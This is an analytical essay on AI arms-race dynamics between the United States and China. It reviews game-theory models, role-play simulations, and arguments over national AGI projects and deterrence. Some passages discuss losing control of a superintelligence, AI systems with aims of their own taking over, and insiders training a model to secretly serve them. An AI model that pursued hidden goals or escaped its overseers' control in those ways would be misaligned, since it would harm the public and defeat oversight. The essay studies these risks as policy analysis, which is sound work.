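*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which measures how fast it could go without precautions. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI works safely equals the winner's *s*. If it doesn't work safely, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

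Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival winning the race safely. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability just under *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as:

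*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The leader can't choose complete safety, because the laggard could then win with a safety level of almost 0.8. That would give the laggard an expected payoff of almost 0.8, more than the 0.5 it gets if the leader succeeds. If the teams could trust each other to take full precautions, both would do better. The leader's expected payoff would be 1 instead of 0.4, and the laggard's would be 0.5 instead of 0.2.

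Suppose the leader starts a national project that raises its lead to 0.3 but alarms its rival so much that enmity rises to 1. Safety falls to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%, because enmity has doubled while the lead has grown by only half. Safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, so a project makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. In this example, enmity would have to stay below 0.75.

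The model therefore supports both Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead can allow more safety work and his critics' warning against hostility. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same level of enmity, but only the trailing team's enmity affects this calculation. A government that wanted to use its lead for safety would need to consider how its victory would look to its rival, whatever its own feelings about that rival.

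Nobody can measure a country's enmity or put its lead on this scale, so the numbers are useful only for comparing one situation with another. The model also doesn't address the hardest question about Aschenbrenner's plan, which is whether a leader would use its lead for safety. The leader in the model always does, because it knows exactly how far ahead it is. A leader with a real lead of 0.2 that believed it was only 0.1 ahead would choose half as much safety as its lead allowed. The United States made a worse mistake during the missile gap years, when many of its officials thought it was behind although it was ahead.

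### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues model many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. The higher *µ* is, the more the race depends on skill and resources rather than on taking risks. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
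| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, extra teams raise the danger by shrinking the leader's margin, which averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

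More information usually raises the danger too. A team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether cutting a precaution will win the race or only add risk to a victory it would have had anyway, but a team that knows its own capability is low has a clear reason to take that risk. When teams also know each other's capabilities, even highly capable ones cut precautions if a rival is close behind.

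Both results have exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity is low. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters enough (high *µ*), adding teams slightly reduces the danger, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win.

Merging laboratories generally makes this race safer, which is a point in favour of a national project. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) similarly concludes that when an industry is split among more firms, more of its resources go to speed. But a merger within one country removes only domestic competitors. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend joint projects and shared discoveries to reduce enmity between nations, and an American project meant to beat China would increase it.

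### How much luck matters

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, but real research is less predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race more "decisive" when a small advantage in performance gives a larger chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 1 on their scale, a state that is 0.2 ahead after subtracting the performance lost to its precautions wins about 55% of the time. At 6, it wins about 77% of the time, and as decisiveness rises without limit, the results approach those of the original model.

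More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each precaution a state gives up adds more to its chance of winning. Luck also weakens the warning that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge. In one example, with enmity at 0.9, this holds only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, learning that one side is far ahead discourages competition, and this benefit outweighs the danger of learning that the two are close.

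AI has features of both kinds of race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as most new AI models are. But nobody can yet predict what building AGI would require, so the last step could depend on luck.

The researchers illustrate their results with four historical cases. The American build-up during the missile gap fits well, as does the treaty in which most countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to get them, at a time when everyone could see how far behind they were. South Africa's secret bomb programme, which the researchers cite as a case where secrecy prevented a race, is weaker evidence because the country's neighbours had little capacity to build a bomb, whether or not they knew about the programme. The cases show that the model can describe real events, but the researchers chose them as illustrations and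 did not test the model against a full list of races.

In *Racing to the Precipice* only the winner can cause a disaster, but several AI developers now release powerful systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model in a way that fits AI better, by making the loser's precautions matter too. They find that each side then takes fewer precautions, because its precautions slow only itself but make both sides safer. Suppose neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9, and each state's precautions count for half of the overall safety. By their formula, each state chooses little more than half the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered.

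### The laggard with a chance

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a longer lead always makes the two-team race safer until the leader reaches complete safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, that a longer lead can make a race less safe. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and each can catch up with the other. In every period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it already understands fairly well, or wait until it understands the technology better. The most powerful version is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

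If the laggard is far behind, it has little chance of winning even by taking risks, so it waits. If it has caught up, it can often get the performance it needs from a safer version. The danger is greatest in between, when the laggard has a real chance of winning, but only by deploying a system it barely understands. The leader may then deploy early as well, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This happens only if enmity is high. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might. A close race is therefore sometimes safer than one with a clear leader, but higher enmity never reduces the danger.

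This result is more worrying for an American AGI project than the worked example above. Even without raising China's enmity, a project that added to the American lead could make the race more dangerous if enmity was already high and the longer lead left China desperate but capable. Chinese models trail American ones by months, so China is plausibly close enough to gamble, though its shortage of chips might put it too far behind to try.

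Making the technology safer can also increase the danger in this model. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and deploying the most powerful version available carries a 21% chance of disaster each time. In the safest equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither state would change alone), both states hold back while one is ahead. If safety research cuts that chance to 16%, both deploy their most powerful version at once, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Further improvements then reduce the danger, because neither state is holding back. Safety research may still be worthwhile, especially when enmity is high and states would deploy anyway, but this result weakens the hope that progress on alignment would make a race safe, since a government might release a somewhat safer system sooner.

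Stafford and colleagues prefer reducing enmity between rivals to having other countries manipulate the gap between them. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) used a related model and found that a leader can sometimes avert a race by sharing other technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they do not build bombs.

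### When rivals can respond

Fear of disaster can also make rivals hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. The level of AI that people can handle safely rises at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm passes that level, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They can race, or they can "pace" by advancing only as fast as the safe level rises.

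Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous it is to develop AI faster than they can make it safe. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, they pace themselves without a government making them. In between, they face what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which each firm will pace itself if it expects the other to and race if it expects the other to race, so either outcome can last.

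Firms will accept a high risk of disaster for profit. Suppose that racing would increase two tied firms' profits by 20% a year, and that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Pacing would then cut their growth to 10%. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, both firms would gain from pacing only if racing carried at least about a 10% risk of disaster each year. These firms count only their own lost profits as a cost of disaster. Firms that also cared about harm to others would pace at a lower risk.

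Information has a different effect here than in *Racing to the Precipice*. If firms can hide what they have built until they deploy it, one can break an understanding and build a lead before the other notices, which makes pacing harder. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team makes one choice and cannot respond to its rivals, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages a team to cut precautions. Rivals that can respond can make their restraint conditional on what they see. AI developers have had many chances to respond to one another because they release new models every few months. In an intelligence explosion they might have only one, and the warning that information about rivals encourages teams to cut precautions would become more relevant.

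Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that faster development gives researchers less time with each generation of AI before the next replaces it, so they get less safety work out of it. Accounting for this would make pacing more valuable than the model implies. But if safety research depends on having the newest systems, as some supporters of racing argue, a pause would slow that research too.

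Two other papers apply the idea of a shared disaster to AGI and superintelligence. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is less hopeful. The two sides are identical in its basic model, but it also discusses a "Saviour's Trap" that could arise when they invest different amounts in safety. A country that thinks its own AI is less likely to go wrong has an extra reason to build it first. Americans and Chinese who trust their own country's laboratories more than the other's may already reason this way.

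### What people do when they fall behind

Unlike real people, the players in these models calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when ahead. Their first choice also predicted their later ones. Their general attitude to risk mattered less than their position in the race.

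This supports the idea of the desperate laggard, but the patterns came from exploratory analysis and other researchers need to repeat the test. The result also suggests that choosing cautious people to run an AI project would help less than supporters of government control might hope, because a cautious person who fell behind might start taking risks too. But participants in a short experiment can't cause a real disaster, and they decide without the advisers, laws and voters that can restrain a government.

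### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 runs of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which people act as governments and technology companies. The games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. Most had 8 to 12 players, although some conference games had as many as 60. At least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training for such work.

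Four teams play, usually the American and Chinese governments and two companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything from a treaty to a blockade, and divides its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. It can keep its choices secret. All the teams commit to their choices before seeing the others', and a facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

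The most advanced level of AI in the game is roughly AGI. When a team deploys it, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds. Several teams often reach this level on the last turn, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending for everybody. If two teams each have an 80% chance of a safe system, both systems are safe only 64% of the time.

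In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it. Players acting as companies told governments how important safety was, then neglected it until the end. Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop AI together, at least one important team usually cheated. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying, and in a small number, someone used nuclear weapons.

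These results give some support to the case for a national project. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought nationalisation was the best solution to the coordination problem, especially when an international agreement accompanied it. Players acting as companies were also less responsible than those acting as governments. But Chinese teams found it easier to nationalise. American governments usually had to settle for partnerships, which often left companies to decide whether to deploy. Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate, and pausing before anyone reached AGI often prevented a catastrophe.

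The unanimous refusal to delay is striking, since many of the players already worried about AI risk, but it is weak evidence of what a real government would do. Players knew that the game was about to end, that deploying AI was a way to win, and that nobody would die if the dice went against them, whereas a president would have to live with the result.

Other findings were partly built into the rules. The designers made companies advance faster than governments could regulate them unless the governments acted early, which helps explain why policy usually lagged behind. The three facilitators had also helped design the game, made many of the rulings and wrote the study. They had written records from only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for much of the rest. Most players were educated people from Europe and North America, who may have had little idea how Chinese leaders would behave.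 For these reasons, we cannot use the number of games that ended in war to estimate the chance of a real war.

The games are better at revealing moves that a model's author left out. In all the models above, a laggard can only go faster, take more risks or wait, but human players soon notice that it can also attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw careful safety work wasted because the state in second place feared permanent domination and started a war before the leader could deploy. Over the years they came to believe that success depended on an agreement guaranteeing each side's independence no matter who built AGI first, and they grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory on those terms.

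## The argument that racing defeats itself

In *Intelligence Rising*, players who were losing the race sometimes attacked the leader. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that real governments would have good reason to do the same. They argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the country that started it to three dangers: war, losing control of the system, and losing democracy at home. The paper was published a month after the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

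Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' premises and argue that they are reasons not to race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They don't defend either assumption, and claim only that anyone who accepts both should want to avoid a race.

The assumption about military advantage holds only if superintelligence brings a very rapid jump in military power, large enough to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. If AI improved armies gradually, rivals could keep up with projects of their own, or see defeat coming and interfere. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, can reject the assumption, and with it the argument, but then has little reason to race.

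### War before the finish

If an American project were about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project finished. It might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. Any of these would risk American retaliation, but Chinese leaders might prefer that risk to permanent subjection, since the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war.

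Katzke and Futerman look for conditions under which a country could race without a serious risk of war. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the rival wouldn't be racing either, and there would be no one to beat. The country might try to hide its project, but this would be hard because the project would need massive data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers. Or the rival might not attack because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be close, and the leader would not have the extra time for safety that Aschenbrenner hopes a lead will provide.

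Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the model's weights, the United States will lose the lead it paid for. If the weights are secure, China has to stop the project instead, and an attack becomes more tempting. Better security, the best-supported part of Aschenbrenner's plan, therefore increases the risk of war.

This dilemma has two weaknesses. First, a thief also needs chips to run and improve a stolen model, and China has far fewer than the United States, so an American project could have its weights stolen and still keep part of its lead. Second, superintelligence has to arrive suddenly to be decisive, but China has to see it coming to attack in time. The more sudden the jump, the weaker the evidence Chinese leaders would have when deciding whether to risk a nuclear war.

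In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also doubt that a preventive attack is likely now. They argue that leaders with no experience of superintelligence will tend to dismiss it as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see the other's AI going through an intelligence explosion. Governments have taken such risks before. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, a shorter version of the Manhattan Trap argument, notes that Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

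A race could also lead to war if superintelligence turned out not to be decisive. James Fearon, whose work Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent opponent. But a government that feared losing its weapons would still be quicker to fire them in a crisis. Governments can't count AI capability as they count missiles, so both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where the United States and China might fight even without an AI race.

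### Losing control

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. They argue that the racers' premises make the danger worse and more likely. It is worse because a system able to defeat every army on Earth could also defeat its owner's. It is more likely because AI would have to improve extremely fast to become decisive, and methods that controlled one generation might fail on a far more capable one a few months later. Competition also increases the danger by drawing researchers away from safety.

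The point about severity follows from the premises. The point about likelihood shows only that control is harder in a fast race than in slow development, so Katzke and Futerman go too far when they conclude that the probability of losing control is high. A supporter of racing might think that speed raises the risk from 1% to 3% and accept the increase, though many specialists would find those figures too low. Roussel cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38% to 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. These are opinions rather than measurements, but governments have little better evidence.

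As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a race that doubled the pace of development would halve the time safety researchers have with each generation of AI. Getting the newest systems sooner would not make up for this, because the researchers would have done less safety work by the time AI reached any given level of capability. A project could compensate by assigning twice as many people and AI systems to safety, but a race gives it a strong reason to use them to speed up development instead.

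Much safety research is also useless unless someone is able to stop when it finds a problem. Developers test models for dangerous abilities and signs of hidden aims. An alarming result helps only if the developer then holds the model back, which developers are less willing to do in a race.

### What alignment would not fix

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean the deaths of at least 100 million people or something comparably bad. Alignment removes only the danger that AI systems with aims of their own take over. The other four would remain even if every system did what its users wanted:

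- A person or group could use an obedient AGI to seize power over everyone else.
- A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- A series of smaller disruptions could weaken societies until they collapsed and could not recover.
- People could hand one decision after another to AI because competitors who did so were getting ahead, until nobody was able to take the decisions back.

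Governments would have to deal with these dangers largely through laws, institutions and treaties. AI may help with some of that work, but progress in machine learning cannot by itself produce an agreement that leaves the loser of a race with no reason to start a war. Legislatures and diplomats also can't work twice as fast just because AI developers do. Some of the dangers would last long after the first AGI is built. Even if a government built one safely, a later president or general could still misuse it.

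The list is persuasive partly because the dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to answer the others. But a race between governments does not increase them all equally. It clearly makes a preventive war more likely. Even if the United States and China agreed not to race, though, competition between companies might lead people to hand over decisions to AI almost as quickly.

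### Power at home

Supporters of a race often say that a democracy must get superintelligence before an authoritarian state does. Katzke and Futerman reply that a system powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would give the few people in charge of it, who might be company executives, the head of a national project or part of the security services, the same advantage over their own country. A coup usually needs the cooperation of many soldiers, some of whom may refuse. An AI that followed every order would remove that obstacle. To protect democracy, the AI would have to refuse unlawful orders, and people would first have to agree on the principles it should put above its operators' instructions. A rushed, secret project would leave little time to reach that agreement and give the public no role in it.

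Katzke and Futerman think that democracy would probably not survive an American victory. Their argument doesn't prove this, since they don't show that every attempt to limit the project's power would fail. But they show that the choice is not simply between American democracy and Chinese dictatorship. Supporters of racing have to explain what would keep the winners accountable once they no longer needed anyone's consent.

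How much power a project concentrates depends on how a government organises it. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one merged Western project with several competing ones. Competing projects have the knowledge and the motive to expose each other's misconduct. They also have to sell their best models to keep up, which gives everyone else access to similar capabilities. A merged project could keep its best systems to itself, and its leaders would work much more closely with the president. Insiders could also more easily train a model to secretly serve them, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover it.

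A government could build in safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, requiring the project to publish its risk assessments, and forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a later government could drop these rules. A company that stops selling its best model loses customers to rivals, but a national project that broke its rules would face consequences only if someone was still strong enough to enforce them.

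Forethought finds the effects on the race harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time to be careful. But China might merge its own laboratories in response, and perhaps do it faster. American leaders who had justified their own merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause. A single project would be easier to guard, but it would attract stronger and earlier attacks. So it might protect the weights better from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which would have the skill to steal them and a new reason to try.

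Forethought concludes that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good because of the danger to democracy, but stresses how uncertain this is. Keeping several companies is a sensible precaution, but it does not fully address Katzke and Futerman's concern. Competitors can restrain one another only while none is far ahead, so if one company reached superintelligence well before the others, its chief executive would have the power that Katzke and Futerman fear.

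### Two dilemmas

Katzke and Futerman think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which racing is the better choice only if the rival races. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so a race would be inevitable despite all these dangers.

They give each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap the 2 and the 0, but only this order fits their description of a trust dilemma.) The United States does better by holding back if China holds back (10 rather than 2) and by racing if China races (1 rather than 0). The same is true for China, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone.

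What the United States should do depends on how likely it thinks China is to hold back. Call that probability *p*. The expected value of holding back is 10*p*. The expected value of racing is 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when:

10*p* > 1 + *p*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/9

So the United States should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12% chance that China will. The threshold is this low because Katzke and Futerman give a lone racer just 2, as they expect it to end up in a war, under an uncontrolled AI or without its democracy. If a lone racer gets 9 instead, the game is still a trust dilemma, because 10 is better than 9. But racing is now worth 9*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 8*p*, so holding back is better only if *p* is more than 1/2. If a lone racer gets more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the United States would do better to race even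 if it were certain that China would hold back.

The threshold for *p* also depends on how bad it is to hold back while the rival races. Katzke and Futerman rate this only slightly worse than both sides racing. Someone who fears permanent Chinese rule might rate it −10. If the payoff for racing alone is again 2, the United States should hold back only if *p* is more than 11/19, or about 58%.

Katzke and Futerman claim that the required trust falls as mutual restraint becomes better than mutual racing. But in all three of these calculations mutual restraint is worth 10 and mutual racing 1, while the required trust ranges from 11% to 58%. A country has to compare what it gains by holding back if its rival does too with what it loses by holding back if its rival races. Both sides in the debate can use the same mathematics and still disagree, because they put different values on being the only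 one to race and the only one to hold back.

### How the payoffs change

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show more of their reasoning about these values. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing and revise it after each of their arguments. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, so the percentage in the last column is only illustrative.

| After considering | Both hold back | Both race | Lone racer | Lone abstainer | Chance of rival's restraint needed to hold back |
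|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | None is enough |
| The risks of a race | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | None is enough |
| Doubts about a decisive lead | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | None is enough |
| The benefits of cooperation | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | More than 33% |

They lower the value of winning alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that a small lead would be decisive. The leader may need to be far ahead, with AI at level 30, say, while its rival's is still at level 15. Supporters of racing seem to imagine instead that AI above a certain level can overwhelm anything less advanced. A rival can prevent a wide gap by stealing the leader's model weights, training its own model on the answers of the leader's model, or sabotaging the leader's data centres. The leader would also need factories to turn better designs into large numbers of weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than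 software. An intelligence explosion could open a wide gap anyway, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

If a small lead is not decisive, governments have less reason to race, but a rival also has less reason to attack the leader. Critics of racing therefore can't rely fully on both the argument that a small lead isn't decisive and the argument that racing invites attack. This does little to help supporters of racing, though, because they would also have less to fear from coming second.

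Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy once a lone racer gets 3. But with their numbers, a country still never does worse by racing, and does better if its rival races. The trust dilemma appears only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that countries can reduce the risks of AI by cooperating. So their conclusion depends on cooperation reducing those risks, as well as on racing being dangerous.

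### Accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% risk

Katzke and Futerman concede that a country could knowingly risk human extinction for its own security. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops. That would end either in loss of control or in Chinese military dominance, which the American government considers equally bad. Stopping would therefore double the risk of the worst outcome, so the government goes ahead.

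The rest of the world would see this differently. If the United States stopped and China also had a 10% chance of losing control, the risk of an uncontrolled superintelligence would be 2% (10% of 20%). By going ahead, the United States would halve the danger to itself but raise the danger to humanity fivefold, from 2% to 10%.

Even a purely selfish government could reach the opposite decision if the numbers changed a little. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to below 10% would make stopping the safer choice. So would a 12% chance that the American project provoked a ruinous attack before it was finished, because the total risk of going ahead would then be about 21%. The example also assumes that China will do nothing if the United States goes ahead, which is hard to believe when China might soon be at its rival's mercy.

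### If the rival races anyway

Supporters of racing reply that American restraint would not stop China. In October 2025 thousands of people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence. Roussel quotes the institute's warning that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

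A company's plan is not government policy, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear determined to race. But a Chinese company could build a dangerous system without a state programme, and American restraint would achieve little unless the Chinese government was willing to stop the company.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic and argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race. That is reasonable if the rival hasn't decided yet, but it leaves out the case that most worries supporters of racing. Stalin would probably have built the hydrogen bomb whatever Truman did, yet according to York's dates, the United States could safely have waited. So a determined rival is a good reason to race only if coming second would also be disastrous.

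Some supporters believe it would be, and a country that shares this belief might race even if it expected to regret it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this situation the "suicide region". Suppose deploying AGI first has an expected value of −2, because of the risk of catastrophe, and coming second has an expected value of −5. Both countries would be better off if neither deployed it, but each races because −2 is better than −5. The paper predicts that voluntary pauses will fail because a promise changes neither number. This prediction holds if each country would still gain by breaking the promise. In a trust dilemma, neither country would gain by breaking it, so a promise could help as long as the other side believed it.

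Roussel works out how bad a catastrophe has to be for a country to hold back. In his model, a country that races and wins has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe, while one that "pauses" develops AI more slowly but completely safely. Suppose two countries are equally advanced and each gains nothing if the other wins. By his formulas for a race in which luck plays a small part, both race if they consider a catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If they consider it more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, they face a trust dilemma. Anyone who expects the catastrophe to be human extinction would put the ratio far above 8.9, whereas an official who pictures a serious but limited accident might put it below 1.6.

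In the model, pausing can be the leader's better choice even when its rival races regardless. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries behaved alike, and both consider a catastrophe 2.5 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard races even if the leader pauses, because it has little to lose. Pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning to 62%, but the leader still does better by pausing, because racing would add too much risk to a contest it will probably win anyway. This supports caution by a country with a long lead. It is weaker support for a moratorium, because a country that stopped work completely could not win.

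A 2026 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in one model. According to Roussel, the model includes what countries earn from AI on the way to AGI, as well as their beliefs about AGI's costs and timing. Those earnings make racing alone more attractive. Katzke and Futerman treat superintelligence as a separate military project, but American companies sell each new model and use the income to build the next. A government that held back would lose some of that income immediately to avoid dangers that might be years away. Roussel points out that politicians who face an election within four years may not choose what is best for their country in the long run.

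This also weakens Katzke and Futerman's hope that two rational governments would need only limited verification. They reason that each would know the other had nothing to gain by cheating. But neither government can see how much the other values winning alone. If American officials suspect that China's figure is 9 rather than 2, they will expect China to race unless it is at least half sure that the United States will hold back. They will then want much better evidence of China's restraint before they hold back themselves.

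## Deterrence and verified restraint as alternatives to a race

A government that wants its rival to hold back can threaten to sabotage the rival's work, or the two can agree on limits that each side can check. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, is the best-known case for starting with threats. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang, who then ran Scale AI, had placed his "AI War" advertisement weeks earlier. All three expect AI to decide the balance of power between states but oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

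### A project that rivals could see

Groves kept the purpose of his factories from most of Congress, but a superintelligence project would be harder to disguise. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the strategy's critics, point out that such a project would need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most AI companies have lax security and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

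A rival that saw such a project would have no reason to trust its owner's intentions. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They therefore expect other powers to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman treat the same danger as a reason not to race, but *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes using it as a deterrent. If every power knows that others will cripple any attempt to dominate them, perhaps none will try. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

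Under MAD, a country that suffers a nuclear attack destroys the attacker in return, whereas under MAIM, a country disables a rival's project before it can produce a weapon. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that, when the United States is ahead, the case for MAIM holds only if superintelligence would let its owner dominate even nuclear powers, China would rather risk war than be dominated, and the United States would rather slow its AI development than fight China.

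The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes how a government might then escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down before the next. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to discuss their red lines, accept inspections, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

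### Terrorists, chips and Taiwan

The other two parts of *Superintelligence Strategy* deal with proliferation and competitiveness. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, governments would track advanced chips much as they track uranium, and developers would guard their model weights and make their systems refuse dangerous requests. To stay competitive, the United States would make more drones and chips at home, since a war over Taiwan could cut off its chip supply. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the deterrence would work but support many of these other measures, which make sense whether or not anyone is racing.

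The parts on deterrence and proliferation are in tension, because weights have to be safe from terrorists while data centres have to stay vulnerable to sabotage by a rival superpower. On RAND's five-level security scale, that means something like level 3, which stops criminal gangs but not states, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted level 5. A company could in principle guard its weights closely and leave its buildings exposed, but many of the measures that keep out thieves, such as vetting staff and isolating networks, also keep out saboteurs.

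### Where is the red line?

AI improves a little at a time, so no single advance is as unmistakable as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney, like MIRI, call this problem salami slicing, because a country can approach a forbidden goal in steps so small that none seems worth a war. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research. A foreign government that had promised to act against "fully autonomous" research would have had to decide whether 26% was close enough, relying only on the company's own figure.

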